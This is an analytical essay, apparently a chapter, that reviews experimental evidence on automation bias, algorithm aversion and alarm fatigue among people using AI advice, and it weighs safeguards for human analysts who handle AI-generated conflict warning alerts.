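*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

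In the easier rounds, people could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. When that advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. West Point's training may explain the gap, but the study's design can't prove it. The public also took the test three years earlier, in 2022, when AI was much less familiar.

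Other good evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement about 7% of the time. The AI's estimates also influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own first estimates did. This effect, called anchoring, could keep an analyst's estimate close to a score of 12% even when the analyst has good reasons to doubt it.

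Such rates depend heavily on which cases the researchers count. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians answered, saw an AI answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. Those 17 cases are 2% of all 736 decisions. A warning team should use a rate like the 35%, because it covers the cases where the human check is needed.

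### Rejecting good advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026) on the security blog Schneier on Security, says that 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a replica of an AI targeting system. They were reluctant to rely on the AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research. In that account, participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from AI, and the researchers found no automation bias.

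These results concern willingness to approve a strike, so they don't show whether the extra caution was a mistake. They also may not apply to lower-stakes responses. Someone who would refuse to bomb a building based on an AI system's alert might still request a satellite photograph of it.

A 2015 study introduced the idea of algorithm aversion, which *Human aversion* (2025) summarises as the tendency to penalise algorithms more than we penalise humans for the same errors. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that this aversion is often stronger among subject experts. This is a worry for warning teams, whose analysts are experts and see most alerts turn out to be false.

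Rejecting a machine's correct output can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

They also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure for aversion is harder to interpret. The number of trials they count almost exactly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. They seem to have counted people who were already right, and so had nothing to change, as rejecting the advice. The 45% therefore doesn't measure how often people refused a correction they needed.

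Asking people whether they trust AI doesn't show whether they catch its errors. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges and found that precision, human control and outside oversight increased their trust. The Australian Army Research Centre instead watched what people did in realistic simulations involving lethal force. Its researchers concluded that users may not always take an AI tool's data into account.

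### When most alerts are false

None of these experiments measured alarm fatigue. Each participant saw 10 to 20 test cases, while the 200-district system sends 109 alerts a year, 100 of them false.

Analyst fatigue could change which alert threshold is best. In the earlier comparison, the medium threshold caught 9 of 10 attacks, while the low one caught all 10 but produced five times as many false alerts. If analysts properly checked 90% of alerts at the medium threshold but only half at the low one, because there were so many, they would recognise about 8 attacks at the medium threshold and 5 at the low one. The low threshold was the best choice when a miss was as bad as 1,000 wasted checks, but with these invented attention rates it would be much worse than the medium one.

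Some loss of interest is reasonable, since an alert that is right one time in twelve (a precision of about 8%) deserves less response than one that is usually right. The danger is that analysts respond even less than the odds justify. At that precision, there is about an 18% chance that the next 20 alerts will all be false, even if the system is working as it should. An analyst who has just seen such a run may conclude that the system is broken.

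The same analyst may trust the system too much when it gives no alert. In the district example, only one attack happens in the 9,891 district-weeks without an alert, so the absence of an alert is correct 99.99% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Warning staff may therefore neglect alerts and also stop checking districts without them, where the model is most likely to miss a new kind of attack. The cadet experiment could not test this because it had no way to measure what people overlook when there is no alert.

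### Does a person with a model do better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits. The pattern matches the same researchers' 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, closer to conventional warning models. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, which puts unlike tasks on one scale. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference.

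| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI usually helps people, but people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 results by which of the two was stronger. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were stronger, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

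The skin-disease experiment seems to fit this pattern. Physicians improved from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was about 87.5% accurate on the 192 questions for which its accuracy can be calculated from the published figures. The comparison is rough because the physicians' score covers a wider set of questions.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study of three tasks in which people working with AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data. This is discouraging for early warning, where we hope people will add most when the model is weakest, such as in predicting a first outbreak of conflict in a peaceful country.

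But the cadets and pathologists had to judge the same images that the AI advised on. A warning analyst can get information the model never had by sending a patrol or phoning someone in the district. These experiments are therefore better evidence about second opinions than about corroboration. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, but it favours having the model scan 200 districts and people investigate the few it flags, rather than having both score the same data.

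### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

The evidence mostly suggests that explanations make people more willing to agree with the AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall share of good decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but they didn't measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

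Sources attached to an answer can influence the person checking it more strongly. When Chanda and colleagues' AI was wrong and the physician saw no support for its answer in the cited sources, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, the physician kept the right one in only 8 of 23 cases. Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when they saw support for it (77% of the time, compared with 34% when they didn't). However, the physicians judged the support themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

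*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. In another study it reviews, explanations that contained errors still made physicians agree more with a diagnosis.

Some findings are more favourable. Explanations made the Israeli personnel less reluctant to use AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. These findings could both result from explanations simply making people agree with the AI more often. If an AI system is right most of the time, more agreement raises average accuracy. But most alerts about rare attacks are false, so an explanation that persuades analysts to believe more of them could do harm.

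*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative. It offers no experimental evidence, but the physicians' behaviour makes the worry credible. An explanation that contains something the analyst can check, such as "phone traffic tripled on Tuesday", is more useful than a fluent account of why an attack is likely.

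### Does faster warning leave less time to think?

A June 2026 commentary from RSIS argues that AI can flag unusual activity and suggest responses in seconds, but leaders still have to judge intentions and consult allies. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what the activity means, so they may move forces first. The other side sees the movement and reacts, and the leaders then have to interpret a situation they have partly created.

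An earlier alert can also give analysts more time to check it. If an alert comes 72 hours before an attack and moving patrols into place takes 12 hours, analysts have 60 hours to check it. An alert 12 hours earlier would give them 72 hours. RSIS accepts that faster warning can strengthen readiness, and it argues for preserving time for reassessment rather than slowing the system down.

I think both points are right, but the extra hours are easy to lose. If a faster system also sends twice as many alerts to the same staff, they have half as much time to work on each one, however early it arrives. Leaders can also lose the hours by reacting visibly as soon as an alert comes in. RSIS suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, whether it is reversible, and whether it creates commitments or narrows later options. A satellite request raises few of these problems, but sending a brigade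 to the border may raise all of them.

Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people 50 media articles and a set of realistic intelligence tasks. Under time pressure, those with an AI tool produced better assessments, and their probability estimates were closer to experts' estimates. The tool searched and summarised the articles and picked out names, so it saved reading time without recommending conclusions.

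In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the AI gave pathologists an answer. A time limit didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it made them rely more on the AI and made the resulting errors larger. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper had mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation. It is sensible to use AI to speed up the reading and to spend the time saved on judgement.

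As Hughes and colleagues warned, checking the AI's answers will use up some of that time. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, accepts this loss in its guidance *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) because checking still contributes to better decisions.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the main remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. None of the experiments above tested either kind on people handling warning alerts, so evidence on whether they work has to come from other tasks.

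Recording one's own judgement before seeing the score is easy and sensible, but it doesn't always prevent over-reliance on the model. The cadets, pathologists and physicians all gave their own answers first, and some still abandoned correct ones. These experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order helped. *AI Consilium* mentions a 2026 medical trial in which AI gave either the first or the second opinion, and both arrangements improved on conventional resources.

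The record is still worth keeping because it shows how much the score changed the analyst's judgement. This is harder to measure with an alert, because an analyst who receives one already knows that the score is high. One solution is to give a colleague evidence on the flagged district and two ordinary ones, without saying which was flagged.

Some evidence supports showing base rates and uncertainty. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Trained staff may therefore pay attention to a track-record sheet, although a sentence about testing is much simpler than a table of precision and recall. According to a research plan from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government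 laboratory, it is still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information that AI systems give them.

The software should also make disagreement easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If an analyst can accept an alert with one click but must fill in a form to dismiss it, the design favours acceptance. Many offices could have the opposite problem, where dismissing an alert takes one click and pursuing it takes an afternoon.

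Dstl recommends that analysts help choose the measures of success, that systems show how they reach their answers, and that developers test the systems with real users as well as in the laboratory. It also suggests a short workload questionnaire before and after a system is introduced. Dstl drew these principles from interviews, observation and reading. It admits that measuring AI's effect on intelligence analysis is difficult, partly because we rarely know what would have happened after a different decision.

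Dstl accepts users' own accounts of how a system is working, even when users misjudge their own performance. These accounts help to find confusing screens and slow data feeds, but they are less useful for finding over-reliance, because the pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more.

A team could measure over-reliance directly by giving analysts test alerts with known answers. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If analysts spotted 16 of 20 faulty alerts, their true success rate would probably be between 56% and 94%. The team could narrow this wide range by running more tests, without waiting for more attacks. The tests should include districts with worrying signs but no alert, to check whether analysts rely too much on the absence of an alert. Staff might respond slowly to a real alert if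 they suspect it is a test, so the team should reveal each test quickly and keep test alerts from reaching anyone who could order action.

A second reviewer helps most when the two work separately. If each would accept a convincing false alert 30% of the time, two independent reviewers would both accept it only 9% of the time. If the second sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time, both would accept it about 20% of the time. As with the two-sensor rule for missile warnings, requiring agreement also loses some real warnings, so disagreement should lead to collecting more information, not to an automatic veto. The closest evidence is Mandel and colleagues' experiment, in which averaging British analysts' separate answers reduced their errors, but those analysts weren't reviewing alerts.

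The alert fatigue example supports limiting the number of alerts, but its attention rates were invented, and a team would have to measure its own. A rigid limit could also withhold alerts when they are most needed. If a crisis spread to 30 districts, a system limited to ten alerts a week would leave out 20 of them. Grouping related alerts into one report, as EMBERS did with duplicates, reduces reviewers' workload without discarding the information.

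The case for protected dissent rests mainly on historical cases, including Vav's warning before the Hamas attack. A team could ask each dissenter for a probability and a reason, require a written reply from someone outside the dissenter's chain of command, and later score the dissent along with the alerts. After a few years, the team would know how often its dissenters had been right and how many false alarms they had raised.
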